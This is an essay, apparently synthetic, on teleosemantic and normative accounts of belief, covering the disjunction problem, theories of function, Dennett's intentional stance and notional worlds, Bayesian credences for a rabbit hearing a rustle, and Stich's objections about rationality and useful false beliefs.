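# What a system ought to believe, given its environment: teleosemantic and normative accounts of belief

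## Belief, content and function

Philosophers use the word "belief" for the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. People can believe something without thinking about it at the time, and many beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head. It is much harder to say what it takes for a person, an animal or a machine to have beliefs, and what makes one belief about foxes and another about the weather. Some philosophers answer these questions by appealing to norms. They hold that what a creature believes depends on what it ought to believe, given its senses, needs and surroundings, or on the functions of its internal mechanisms.

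A rabbit feeding at the edge of a field hears a rustle in the hedge and bolts for its burrow. We would naturally say that the rabbit believed there was a fox in the hedge, or perhaps just that there was danger. We would say about as naturally that it should have believed this, since foxes hunt along hedges, rabbits hear well, and a rabbit that waits for proof will not survive long. If the wind made the noise, the belief was false, but in one sense nothing went wrong with the rabbit, because its ears and nerves did what they are for.

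### Two questions about one belief

People often conflate the question of what makes a state of the rabbit a belief, rather than a desire or a reflex, with the question of what gives that belief its content, so that it concerns a fox rather than, say, a noise. An answer to one can leave the other unanswered.

The content of a mental state is what the state is about. For a belief, this is the condition under which the belief is true. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as a pattern of firing in a rabbit's brain. Different vehicles can carry the same content, just as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same thing. People can also have different attitudes toward the same content. A farmer may believe that it will rain while a camper fears that it will, so the content alone does not determine whether a state is a belief.

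Many philosophers and cognitive scientists settle that second matter by looking at the role the state plays. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe this role in terms of what typically causes a belief (mostly evidence for it), what actions the belief typically causes, and how it interacts with other mental states, for instance in reasoning. This description already depends on content, because a belief tends to produce behaviour that would satisfy the believer's desires if its content were true, and nobody can look for that pattern without some idea of what the content is.

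A state can also have content without being a belief. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards the low-oxygen water where they thrive. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a system like this can represent the direction of safe water. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that he did not attribute beliefs to the bacteria, because they have no integrated set of such states and cannot learn by association. Dretske thought the question of how rich a creature's inner life must be for the word "belief" to apply was largely about terminology.

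### The small fox and the cat

A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts, as a false belief does. Many philosophers treat the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representing anything. A state is the belief that today is sunny only if it would be true on sunny days and false on other days.

Many things carry information without being able to misrepresent. Smoke in a forest means fire only in the sense that a fire is really there, so if there was no fire, the smoke never meant one. The sentence "Colleen has measles", by contrast, keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well. Beliefs are like the sentence in this respect, but the most obvious way of explaining their content without presupposing it treats them like smoke, and so leaves no room for false beliefs.

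The crude causal theory holds that a type of mental state R represents the presence of an F if and only if R is always caused by the presence of an F. The theory is attractive because it mentions only causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a woman called Joan, whose belief that there is a cat in front of her is usually caused by a cat. One day a small fox causes it instead. We want to say that R means *cat* and that Joan has made a mistake. But according to the theory, R's causes determine its content, and they now include a small fox, so R must mean *cat or small fox*. Joan's belief is then true, because there is a small fox in front of her, so the theory implies that she has made no mistake.

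The same thing happens with every other mistake Joan might make, because anything that wrongly causes R becomes one of the things R is about. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" that each new cause adds to the content. Robert Cummins argues in the chapter *Covariance II* that any reason a causal theorist has for thinking that a state misrepresents is, for that theorist, a better reason for thinking that someone has misdescribed its content.

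Cummins rejects the possible reply that only reliable causes should count. He argues that almost any cause is reliable once we describe the circumstances in enough detail, and that some mistakes are regular anyway, as when a person always takes shrews for mice.

Another reply restricts the theory to good conditions. In daylight and at close range, only cats produce R, so R means *cat*. This is more promising, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists several difficulties. Even in perfect light, the image of a cat on Joan's retina also produces R, so the restriction doesn't explain why R is about the cat and not the image. Fodor also asked why a state that means *cat* in good light should still mean *cat* in bad light, where the mistakes happen. And it is hard to define good conditions except as those in which the perceiver gets things right, which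 relies on the notion the theory is meant to explain.

Fodor's own solution relies on how the causal links depend on each other. Small foxes produce R only because they look like cats and cats produce R. If cats stopped producing R, foxes would too, whereas Joan could learn to tell foxes apart and still respond to cats. So R means *cat*. Cummins objects that the two halves of this argument depend on different imagined changes: in one, a catlike look stops producing R, and in the other, foxes stop having the look. No single way of imagining the break gives both verdicts Fodor needs. Cummins admits he has no decisive rebuttal to someone who evaluates the two halves by separate rules, but doubts that anything so contrived could explain why the state means what it does. That complaint seems fair, and no rival way of sorting the causes has won general agreement either.

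A thought can have a cause other than what it is about, even when the thinker has made no error. For example, a listener who is asked what kind of animal is named Fido may think of dogs without making a mistake. The causal theorist must still explain why the thought is about dogs and not about the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this case to argue that the disjunction problem and the problem of false belief are not quite the same.

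The theory does not distinguish between the causes that R is there to respond to and those that merely happen to set it off. Counting cases cannot establish this distinction, because most of the rustles that send rabbits running may well be caused by wind. Many philosophers have tried to explain the distinction using the notion of a function.

### Two senses of "function"

The heart pumps blood, and it also makes a thumping noise. Everyone agrees that its function is to pump. They disagree about why.

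One answer is that a trait's function is its *selected function*, the effect for which natural selection, learning or some similar process favoured it. Hearts exist today because the hearts of earlier animals pumped blood, which helped those animals survive and breed. The thumping of those hearts gave no such help. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends this account for biology. The relevant selection can be fairly recent. For example, selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but flight is no longer the function of penguins' flippers.

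On the other answer, a part's function depends on how the system works now. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that when scientists talk of functions, they are mostly explaining how a whole does something by dividing the task among its parts. An assembly line can build a car because each station can do its own job, and a station's function is whatever it does that helps explain how the line builds the car. Formally, a part *x* of a system *s* has the function of doing φ, relative to an analysis of the capacity of *s* to do ψ, just in case *x* can do φ in *s* and the analysis adequately explains the capacity for ψ partly by citing *x*'s ability to do φ. For example, the heart is a pump relative to an account of how the body transports oxygen and waste. This kind of function is called a *causal-role function*, and it does not depend on the part's history.

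Cummins's definition requires that *x* be capable of φ. By this definition, pumping is not the function of a heart too diseased to pump, so the heart does not count as failing to perform its function. A selected function, by contrast, depends on history. The sick heart descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping, so it still has that function and fails to perform it. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* gives this difference as one of the main reasons for defining functions by history.

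Defenders of causal-role accounts of function have tried to explain malfunction. Some say that a heart malfunctions when it cannot do what hearts typically do. Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, replies that if everyone's heart stopped pumping at once, the typical heart would not pump, so no heart would count as malfunctioning. The natural fix is to average over a long stretch of the past, but that makes the account historical. Others say that a part malfunctions when it cannot do what we want of it. Garson objects that he would prefer not to need sleep, yet needing sleep is not a malfunction.

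Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, challenges the standard argument more directly, arguing that it relies on a vague use of "capable". A failing heart may be able to pump efficiently with medication but not without it. It therefore has one capacity, which gives it a causal-role function, and lacks another, which makes it dysfunctional, without contradiction. Conley is right that the usual argument is too hasty. But the reply depends on treating some circumstances as the normal ones in which a heart ought to manage unaided, and past selection is an obvious way to pick them out. Conley grants that the proposal blurs the line between the two approaches.

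The historical account has problems too. Paul Sheldon Davies has argued that selected functions also rule out malfunction, and Sullivan-Bissett thinks the objection is strong enough that the theory must be adjusted to say what makes a defective item a member of the kind that has the function. Still, selected functions make the most straightforward sense of the idea that a thing can have a function and fail to perform it, which a theory of false belief needs. If Joan's state R, or whatever in Joan uses R, has a function that depends on cats, then a small fox can trigger R without becoming part of what R means.

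An animal can have a false belief without malfunctioning, though, as the rabbit did when it fled from the wind. On accounts of this sort, function helps determine what the rabbit's state is about, and whether the state is true depends on what is in the hedge.

### What kind of "should" this is

The "should" in "a heart should pump blood" is descriptive, unlike the prescriptive "should" in "you should keep your promises." A person who ignores the prescription to keep promises is open to criticism. The sentence about hearts describes what hearts are for, and it would remain true even if nobody had any reason to want a particular heart to beat. In the same sense, a mosquito's mouthparts should pierce skin, but that gives no one a reason to let a mosquito bite them.

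Philosophers who explain content by function generally use "should" descriptively. They heed David Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is", and they treat the norms of both function and content as matters of fact. For them, a functional norm is a standard by which a thing counts as working properly or malfunctioning, and it doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything without a further premise.

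Everyday claims about what someone ought to believe seem to appeal to epistemic norms as well. These are standards for belief as such, for example that one should believe only what is true or what the evidence supports. Some philosophers build such norms into the nature of belief. Nick Zangwill holds that part of what it is to believe something is that anyone who believes P, and believes that P implies Q, *should* believe Q. If belief is instead defined by its causes and effects, it follows only that such a person typically *will* believe Q. When we say that the rabbit should have believed there was a fox, we may mean that its hearing is for detecting predators, or that it was sensible to conclude there was a fox. Neither claim follows from the other without further argument.

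### Where the three approaches stand

Daniel Dennett answers both questions with a single procedure. We treat the rabbit as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. On his view, if the strategy captures a pattern in the rabbit's behaviour that would otherwise be hard to see, then the rabbit has beliefs, and they are the ones the interpretation assigns to it. Philosophers call this view interpretationism. It does not require any one state in the rabbit's brain to carry the content *there is a fox in the hedge*.

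Representationalism does require a theory of content. It holds that to have a belief is to have an internal state that has the right content and plays the right role. This explains what makes a state a belief, but not where its content comes from. The causal theories that had difficulty with the small fox example were attempts to explain that.

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which content depends at least partly on selected functions. Its defenders usually accept that there are internal vehicles and appeal to history to explain what those vehicles mean. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, they have said less about what makes a state a representation in the first place. Their theories imply even less about which representations are beliefs.

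Teleosemantics and representationalism are compatible, and many philosophers hold both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ruth Millikan and Dretske, two founders of teleosemantics, as leading representationalists alongside Fodor. All three disagree with Dennett about whether a creature's internal structure matters in its own right to what it believes. In the encyclopedia's example, an alien called Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like his neighbours. An interpretationist can credit Rudolfo with beliefs about tax deadlines whatever is in his head, while a representationalist would first need to know whether his head contains the right kind of representations.

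Representationalists disagree among themselves about a different case, in which two creatures have inner states with exactly the same causes and effects today but different histories of selection or learning. Millikan can say that the states differ in content because their histories differ. Fodor's account of the cat and the fox rests on how a creature is disposed to respond now, so he has no such reason to distinguish them.

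## Attributing the beliefs a system ought to have

Dennett's account starts from the task of predicting what something will do. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go, without having studied mice. We assume that the mouse sees what is in front of it, and so believes there is a cat at one hole and cheese at the other. We also assume that it wants to eat and to avoid danger. Then we work out what an animal with those beliefs and desires would sensibly do, and expect the mouse to do that.

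Ten years later, in a paper called "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology" (1981), Dennett put the assumptions behind such predictions into three principles. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes them. In substance they are:

1. A system has the beliefs it ought to have, given its perceptual capacities, its epistemic needs and its biography.
2. It has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the most practicable ways of meeting them.
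3. It does what it would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires to do.

A system's epistemic needs are what it needs to know to get by, and its biography is what has happened to it. A mouse doesn't need to know a cat's name, and a mouse that has spent its life in a laboratory may know nothing about cats. Dennett inferred that a system's beliefs will generally be true and relevant to its life, and that evolved creatures will want to survive and reproduce, and therefore want food, security and whatever else they think serves those ends.

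Dennett knew that these principles were loose, and he hoped that a general theory of rationality, related to logic, decision theory and game theory, would eventually replace them. Stich points out that we cannot yet use any of those disciplines to work out which beliefs a given organism ought to have. He also doubts that real believers are as rational as Dennett needs them to be. In *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?* Fodor and Ernest Lepore dispute that attributing beliefs depends on norms at all.

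### Three ways to predict something

Dennett compares the intentional stance with two other strategies for predicting what a thing will do. When we take the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's materials and condition. A cook does this in a small way when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. When we take the *design stance*, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method is only reliable while the clock works as designed, so we need the physical stance to predict what the clock will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium.

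Predicting a system's behavior from the intentional stance requires more assumptions than predicting it from the design stance. Dennett's main example in 1971 was a chess computer whose program had become too complex for even its designers to predict. An opponent could still anticipate many of its moves by working out the best move, given the rules, the goal of winning and the computer's information about the board. This method assumes that the computer is both working properly and well designed, so a prediction can fail even when nothing has broken, because the program plays badly.

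Dennett's reason for assuming good design in living things was natural selection. He imagined travellers reaching a distant planet whose inhabitants may be nothing like human beings. If those creatures evolved, they must respond to at least some of the common events around them in ways that help them survive and reproduce. The travellers can find out what endangers and what sustains creatures with that constitution, work out which goals and what information would serve them, and attribute desires and beliefs accordingly. This method is circular, since the travellers infer beliefs partly from desires and desires partly from beliefs. Dennett accepted the circularity, but thought that the creatures' needs, the regularities in their behaviour and the assumption of good design would constrain the attributions. The method depends heavily on that last assumption, and the planet example gives no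 independent support for it.

Dennett later strengthened the link with evolution, arguing that an animal has beliefs and desires only in virtue of what selection favoured its features for, much as a vending machine's states have meaning only relative to what its owners want it for. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts most of Dennett's approach but rejects this claim. He asks how people could have attributed beliefs for centuries before anyone had thought of natural selection. In his view, what matters is how the animal behaves, or would behave, in various environments, and we can know that without knowing how the animal came to be that way. Bennett seems to be right about how people attribute beliefs, but it is harder to say whether he is also right about what makes the attributions true.

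### From exposure to belief

Dennett (1981) describes the procedure most fully in *True Believers*. Once we have decided to treat something as a rational agent, we work out its beliefs and then its desires, both from its place in the world and its purpose.

Dennett's method for attributing beliefs starts from the truism that people come to know about the things they are exposed to. We hold to this so firmly that if a man watched someone load a gun and later said he didn't know it was loaded, we wouldn't believe him without an extraordinary story. But people don't learn everything their senses make available. Dennett could easily find out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in a room he is in, but he has no belief about it because he doesn't normally care. His working rule is to credit a system with believing all the truths that matter to its interests and that its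 experience so far has made available.

He treats this as a consequence of the more basic rule that we should attribute to a system the beliefs it ought to have. A creature's senses and biography together determine which truths it can learn, and its needs determine which of those are worth learning.

The working rule attributes slightly too much, because people forget even important things. It also leaves out false beliefs. Dennett answers that every false belief needs a special history, made up mainly of true beliefs. Someone may falsely believe a story because he correctly believes that Jones told it to him, that Jones is clever and that Jones had no wish to deceive him. Someone else may falsely believe that there is a snake on a barstool because he correctly believes that he is sitting a yard away and seems to see one. The rabbit that fled from the wind is a similar case, since it did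 hear a sound from the hedge.

Exposure to a truth is usually enough to explain why someone believes it, but a false belief needs a further explanation, such as an illusion, a lapse of memory or a lie. Dennett tells of a man who telephoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when he heard that they are not. The man may really have believed that they were, but we would want to know how he came to believe it. Dennett doubts that there is an agreed way to count beliefs, but guesses that if there were, fewer than a tenth of anyone's beliefs would fall outside the working rule.

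We attribute desires in much the same way. We assume that people want to survive, avoid pain, eat and be comfortable, and we don't ask for a further reason. A strange or self-destructive desire needs a special explanation, just as a false belief does.

Language complicates the attribution of beliefs and desires. A customer may order a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Without those words, nobody could have attributed so specific a desire to him, and he may not have had one until he had to say something to the waiter. Dennett thinks conversation forces us to make our beliefs more precise too. Many of our beliefs, and all of a mouse's, may be less precise than sentences, though the effect of language makes it tempting to think of beliefs as sentences stored in the head.

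We start by assuming that people are perfectly rational, which in principle means that they believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and we lower our estimate of their rationality as we learn more. Only the consequences that bear on what a person is about to do matter in practice.

### Being predictable and being a believer

Someone could use this procedure and still deny that mice or chess computers really believe anything. Dennett's 1971 position allowed this, since he said only that ascribing beliefs to a chess computer helps us predict it, and that whether we called them beliefs or something else made no difference to the calculation. By 1981 he held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the full sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. On this view, for such a system to believe a particular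 thing is for its most predictive interpretation to include that belief.

This seems to count far too many things as believers. Dennett imagines someone treating the lectern in a lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does, so the account needs to explain why the lectern isn't a believer.

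Dennett replies that we already knew what the lectern would do and made up a belief and a desire to match, so the intentional stance gave us no new predictive power. With people, animals and some computers, the intentional stance is often the only method we can use. But this reply appears to make belief depend on who is predicting. An engineer who understands a thermostat can predict what it will do without attributing desires to it, and a good enough physicist could presumably do the same with us.

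Robert Nozick had raised this objection by imagining Martians so intelligent that we are to them what thermostats are to engineers. They can track every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing share prices days ahead without treating anyone as a believer. If being a believer just means that others need the intentional stance to predict you, then we aren't believers from the Martians' point of view.

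Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. He or someone else could have placed the same order through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a pattern in the world, just as someone who thinks only one shape of spark plug could work has not understood the engine.

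He adds a contest between a Martian and a human, who both observe Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She asks her husband whether he is bringing the boss to dinner within the hour, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. This success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating a great many other things, including that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision.

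Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who enters a contest with a human is already treating the human as having beliefs and wanting to win. He uses this flaw to argue that beings who observe, predict and communicate have to take the intentional stance toward themselves and one another. The Martians must therefore have the concept of belief, even if they fail to apply it to us.

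We can therefore choose whether to take the intentional stance, but not how well it works. Dennett also holds that the patterns are imperfect. When someone deceives himself or seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes, and two different interpretations may do equally well. Dennett considers this consistent with objectivity, since it is an objective fact that neither interpretation does better.

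It is less clear that the Martian argument deals with the lectern, or with other simple things. Bennett suggests a stricter test, which he calls the unity condition. A sea creature might wave its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. We can describe everything it does with one stimulus and one response, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. Another animal might get food in many ways, prompted by many sights and smells. These situations have in common only that each is, or closely resembles, one in which the animal can do something to get food. A description of what the animal wants and believes groups them together, while a chemical or physiological description would not.

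Bennett complains that Dennett described this advantage but never made it a requirement. The requirement gives a better reason than Dennett's own for denying that the lectern has beliefs, because it doesn't depend on what anyone already knew. It also excludes ordinary thermostats, which Dennett was willing to count as believers.

### The thermostat's niche

Dennett keeps the thermostat as an example to show what it would take to turn its states into proper beliefs. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so it is too generous to grant it half a dozen beliefs about the temperature of the room, whether the boiler is running and what switching it on would do. We can say only that it can believe that some *A* is too *F* or too *G*, and that if it wants *A* to be more *F* it should do *K*. With different attachments, the same mechanism could control the level of water in a tank or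 the speed of a train, so nothing about the mechanism itself makes its states concern temperature.

Now suppose we give it an eye that can pick out people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. We also give it some geography, so that if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. It now also chooses the fuel for the boiler, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

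Each addition gives the device's internal states more causes and effects, which makes it harder to find another job for the device. A mechanism that responds to shivering people and buys boiler fuel could not run a train, for example. Dennett explains this with terms from logic. If we treat the device's states as a formal system, each addition shrinks the set of situations that would fit the system equally well. The set may never shrink to exactly one in principle, but it can come close in practice. At that point we say the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room, partly because of where it is and what it does there, and partly because we cannot think of another niche in which it would work.

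In a footnote, Dennett credits John McCarthy with an analogy from code-breaking. A very short coded message may have several unrelated solutions that all make sense. The longer the message, the less likely a second solution is to fit.

The environment also constrains the states of the more elaborate thermostat. If someone moves it to a water tank, its senses will register the difference and its states will change to suit, whereas the simple thermostat would carry on exactly as before. Dennett thinks that this close fit between a system's organisation and its surroundings is what people mean when they say that an organism represents its environment. On his view, we first find that the intentional stance works on something, and only then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations because of their role in guiding its behaviour.

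Fit narrows down what kind of thing a belief could be about, but it may not pick out the particular thing. Dennett says that a thermostat's state is about the boiler to which the thermostat is attached, and he gives the same answer for us. Hilary Putnam had imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the stuff people there call water has a different chemical composition. A person moved there overnight would notice no difference. So although our beliefs fit very few environments, they may still fit more than one, and it takes our actual connections to settle that a belief is about the boiler in this cellar and not its twin.

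The argument severely limits what a believer can be like inside, since a simple mechanism could not respond in so many ways. But Dennett allows two believers to have different designs. He describes two robots, Ruth and Sally, who act just as a woman called Mary does, and he attributes the same beliefs to all three even though Sally runs on a quite different program. The argument relies on what the device can do and on its present connections, without mentioning its history. This fits poorly with Dennett's later claim that beliefs depend on what selection favoured.

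### Notional worlds

If a system's organisation fits only certain environments, we might try to infer its view of the world from those environments. Dennett proposed this in "Beyond Belief" (1982). A creature's *notional world* is the environment, or class of environments, to which the creature in its current state is best suited. A rabbit on an island without foxes still has sharp hearing and bolts readily, so its notional world would presumably contain predators even though its real one does not.

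Dennett wanted a way to describe what a person on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth have in common, which philosophers call narrow content because it depends only on what is inside the thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* lists two attractions of his proposal. We don't need to know already what the creature's states are about, and the proposal applies to cats and dogs because the creature needn't be able to answer questions.

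The entry also describes several difficulties. One is that the proposal may give us a creature's overall view of the world without identifying which part of it belongs to which belief. Another is that bodies are suited to many facts that their owners have no beliefs about. A baby pulls its hand away from something hot, which is useful only in a world where heat does damage, but it doesn't follow that the baby believes heat does damage.

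The proposal also seems to get some beliefs backwards. Someone who believes that a homicidal maniac is after him would do much better in a world without the maniac. If his notional world is the one in which he would do best, it leaves out the maniac. Robert Stalnaker suggests instead reading Dennett as saying that the notional world is the one the person is best prepared to cope with. This helps with the maniac, but a person with martial arts training is prepared for attackers he doesn't believe exist.

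Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, adds that people have beliefs about distant matters that make no difference to how well they do. He prefers to define a person's notional world as one in which all of their beliefs, or as many as possible, would be true. His example is Saul Kripke's character Pierre, who has heard that a faraway city called Londres is pretty and lives in a grimy place called London, unaware that they are the same city. Pierre's notional world contains two cities, and if he lived there he would be right about everything and seldom surprised. This definition surely captures how things seem to Pierre better than Dennett's does. But we can construct this world only if we already know what Pierre believes, so the definition loses the appeal of Dennett's version, which was to explain how beliefs get their content.

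To describe a creature's notional world, we look at the creature and work out what surroundings it is built for, which reverses the original rule of working out what it ought to believe from the surroundings it is in. The two methods will agree only when the creature lives in the kind of surroundings it is built for.

### How strongly the animal ought to believe

Dennett gave no formula for working out what a system ought to believe. One way to do so is to imagine an *ideal observer*, a reasoner who makes the best possible use of the available information, and say that the system ought to believe what the ideal observer would believe in its place. The ideal observer has degrees of belief, or credences, which run from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

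Suppose that a rustle occurs with probability 0.9 if a predator is near and 0.1 if not. Let *b* be the base rate, the proportion of the time that a predator is near. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a credence in the light of evidence, gives the credence that the animal ought to have on hearing a rustle:

credence = 0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*))

Where predators are near 2% of the time, the probability that one is near, given a rustle, is 0.018/0.116, or about 0.16. This is low for such a reliable cue because predators are rarely near. Out of 1,000 occasions, a predator is near on 20, and the animal hears a rustle on 18 of them. It also hears a rustle on 98 of the other 980, so only 18 of the 116 rustles come with a predator.

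Where predators are near 30% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79, because 270 rustles come with a predator and 70 do not. Two animals with identical ears that hear the same sound ought to hold very different credences because they live in different places. Silence ought to leave the first animal with a credence of about 0.002 and the second with one of about 0.05. At a base rate of 10%, a rustle ought to leave an animal with a credence of 0.5 that a predator is near.

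The formula separates factors that Dennett's principle about belief combines. The animal's perceptual capacities determine the 0.9 and the 0.1, since sharper hearing would increase the difference between them. Its niche determines the base rate. Its epistemic needs explain why it should have a credence about predators rather than about the ratio of oak to beech leaves in the hedge.

It also separates what an animal ought to believe from what is true. An animal in the dangerous place that hears one of the 70 false alarms ought to hold a credence of 0.79 that a predator is near, and it has done nothing wrong. Dennett expected the beliefs an animal ought to have to be mostly true, and he explained each exception separately. But we should expect some confident mistakes even from an animal that uses its evidence perfectly.

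What the animal should do also depends on the stakes. At a credence of 0.16, running may still be right if a needless dash does little harm and staying put could be fatal. An observer who sees both animals bolt therefore can't tell from that alone which is more convinced. This is Dennett's circle again, since the same behaviour can fit a stronger belief with a weaker desire, or the reverse.

Dennett's wording leaves open which base rate the calculation should use. Suppose an animal has spent its life in the safe place and someone moved it to the dangerous one last night. Its biography supports a credence of 0.16, while its present surroundings support 0.79. "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology" mentions biography and *True Believers* mentions the agent's place in the world, and these two criteria give different answers here. It seems harsh to say that the animal ought already to believe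 something it has had no chance to learn, so biography looks like the better guide to what it ought to believe, even if the present base rate is the better guide to whether it will survive. One could also use the base rate its ancestors faced, if that shaped its responses.

Bayes' rule does not determine which of these base rates to use. It also does not settle what the animal's state is about, because the calculation starts from the hypothesis that a predator is near. Someone who thought the state was about loud noises, or things best avoided, would put in different numbers and get a different credence. To settle what the state is about, Dennett has to rely on the kind of fit he described with the thermostat.

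## Whether evolved systems must have mostly true and rational beliefs

Dennett's procedure credits a creature with the beliefs it ought to have, so it works only on creatures whose actual beliefs are close to those. He expected this of living things because of natural selection. Animals act on their beliefs, and an animal that mistakes cliffs for level ground will probably die before it breeds. After enough generations, the surviving animals should mostly believe truths, at least about what matters to their survival, and draw sensible conclusions from them.

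In 1971 Dennett said that the ability to form beliefs would not help a creature survive unless those beliefs were true. He called this wording eccentric because it suggests that a species might try out a faculty for mostly false beliefs and then lose it. He thought there could be no such faculty, since a system of mostly false states wouldn't deserve to be called a belief system. The first claim is about the history of life and the second is about the concept of belief, so they need different support.

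### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich imagines buying lemonade from a neighbourhood boy who gives him two cents too little in change. According to Dennett, when someone doesn't act as a rational agent would, we first look for a belief or desire we had missed. Perhaps the boy thinks that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or perhaps he is a cheat. Stich replies that nobody would think of these explanations first, and that we would assume the boy isn't yet very good at sums.

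Stich finds two ways of handling such cases in Dennett's work. The "hard line" keeps to the ideally rational believer and holds that when a person has a lapse, we can no longer describe them in terms of beliefs and must consider how they are built instead. But we describe lapses in terms of belief all the time, and we often need to. Stich gives the example of Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to prevent an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a warning, but nobody could have known that the data implied it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. An ideally rational believer would have accepted the equation, but we don't blame Oscar for failing to.

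Otto, who works at the same factory, has memorised the instruction to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. He sees it flash and does nothing. If he said that evacuating had never occurred to him, we would not accept the excuse and would suspect a hidden motive. Neither Oscar nor Otto is perfectly rational, but we can imagine only Oscar's failure in ourselves.

The "soft line" allows for imperfect believers, each with particular limits of memory or reasoning, and looks for the one that best predicts a given person's behavior. Stich prefers this, but Dennett doubted it, comparing a permitted level of error to a chess rule that makes a game legal if it contains no more than *k* illegal moves. Dennett later accepted that we learn from experience what mistakes people tend to make, but he insisted that we add this knowledge to a basic framework of norms. Stich would drop the framework,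 and he thinks we attribute beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves, which explains why we have trouble attributing beliefs to people whose thinking is very strange but not to those who make ordinary slips.

Dennett answered Stich in "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981), filling in the details of the lemonade stand. The lemonade costs 12 cents, and the boy takes a quarter and hands back a dime and a penny. If we point out the mistake, we expect him to look surprised because we think he believed he had given the right change, to blush because we think he doesn't want to cheat anyone, and to find two more cents. But he presumably also knows that 25 minus 12 is 13, and that a dime and a penny make 11. Dennett doubted that there was a good answer to exactly which of these things the boy failed to believe when he made the mistake. For his standard of rationality, Dennett relied on people's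 shared sense of what is reasonable. He denied that being rational meant believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, and he declined to define it as whatever evolution has given us.

Dennett is right that we assume a good deal of rationality even when we describe a mistake, but it doesn't follow that we have to assume perfect rationality, or that "he's bad at sums" is a poor explanation. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?*, point out that attributing beliefs would have some predictive value even if people drew the obvious conclusion only 87% of the time. We can also predict irrational behaviour directly. If we know that a chess opponent always falls for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, we can set one up without knowing what is wrong with his planning. Someone could reply that we must find him mostly sensible before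 we can interpret him as playing chess at all, but Fodor and Lepore say that this needs an argument, and Dennett hasn't given one.

### From useful to true, and from true to rational

Stich has two objections to the evolutionary argument itself. First, selection favours beliefs that help an animal survive and reproduce, and in some circumstances false beliefs will help more than true ones. Second, even if selection did favour true beliefs, it might not favour rational ways of arriving at them. For example, judging how common an illness is by how easily examples come to mind is an unsound method, but it may work quite well in a village, where the examples are neighbours. It may work badly after a week of watching the news.

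Dennett could avoid both objections by defining what a creature ought to believe as whatever selection favours its believing. Evolved creatures would then believe what they ought by definition, except when they malfunction. Stich thinks that Dennett sometimes leaned towards this view, but argues that he would lose too much by adopting it. We could no longer use logic and decision theory to work out what a creature ought to believe. We would have to study its body, surroundings and ancestry in detail, which is work the intentional stance was supposed to save us.

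### The cautious eater

Stich gives an example of useful false beliefs. An animal with many kinds of food available falls ill once after eating one of them, and comes to believe that all similar foods are poisonous. Most of its resulting beliefs about particular foods are false, but it seldom gets poisoned, and it rarely goes hungry because it has other food to eat.

We can put numbers on this. Suppose that a food has a 5% chance of being toxic, that poisoning costs the animal 50 units of fitness (its prospects of surviving and reproducing), and that missing a safe meal costs 1. The average costs are then:

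- avoiding the food: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95
- eating the food: 0.05 × 50 = 2.5

Over 100 encounters, an animal that always avoids the food loses 95 units and one that always eats it loses 250. Selection therefore favours treating the food as poison, though it is safe 19 times in 20. With these losses, avoiding a food is better whenever the chance that it is toxic exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

Dennett had accepted a similar point in 1987. He imagined a beast that has to judge which rivals it can beat, and thought it might do better to wrongly believe that it can't beat some of them, since erring on the side of prudence is often a good strategy.

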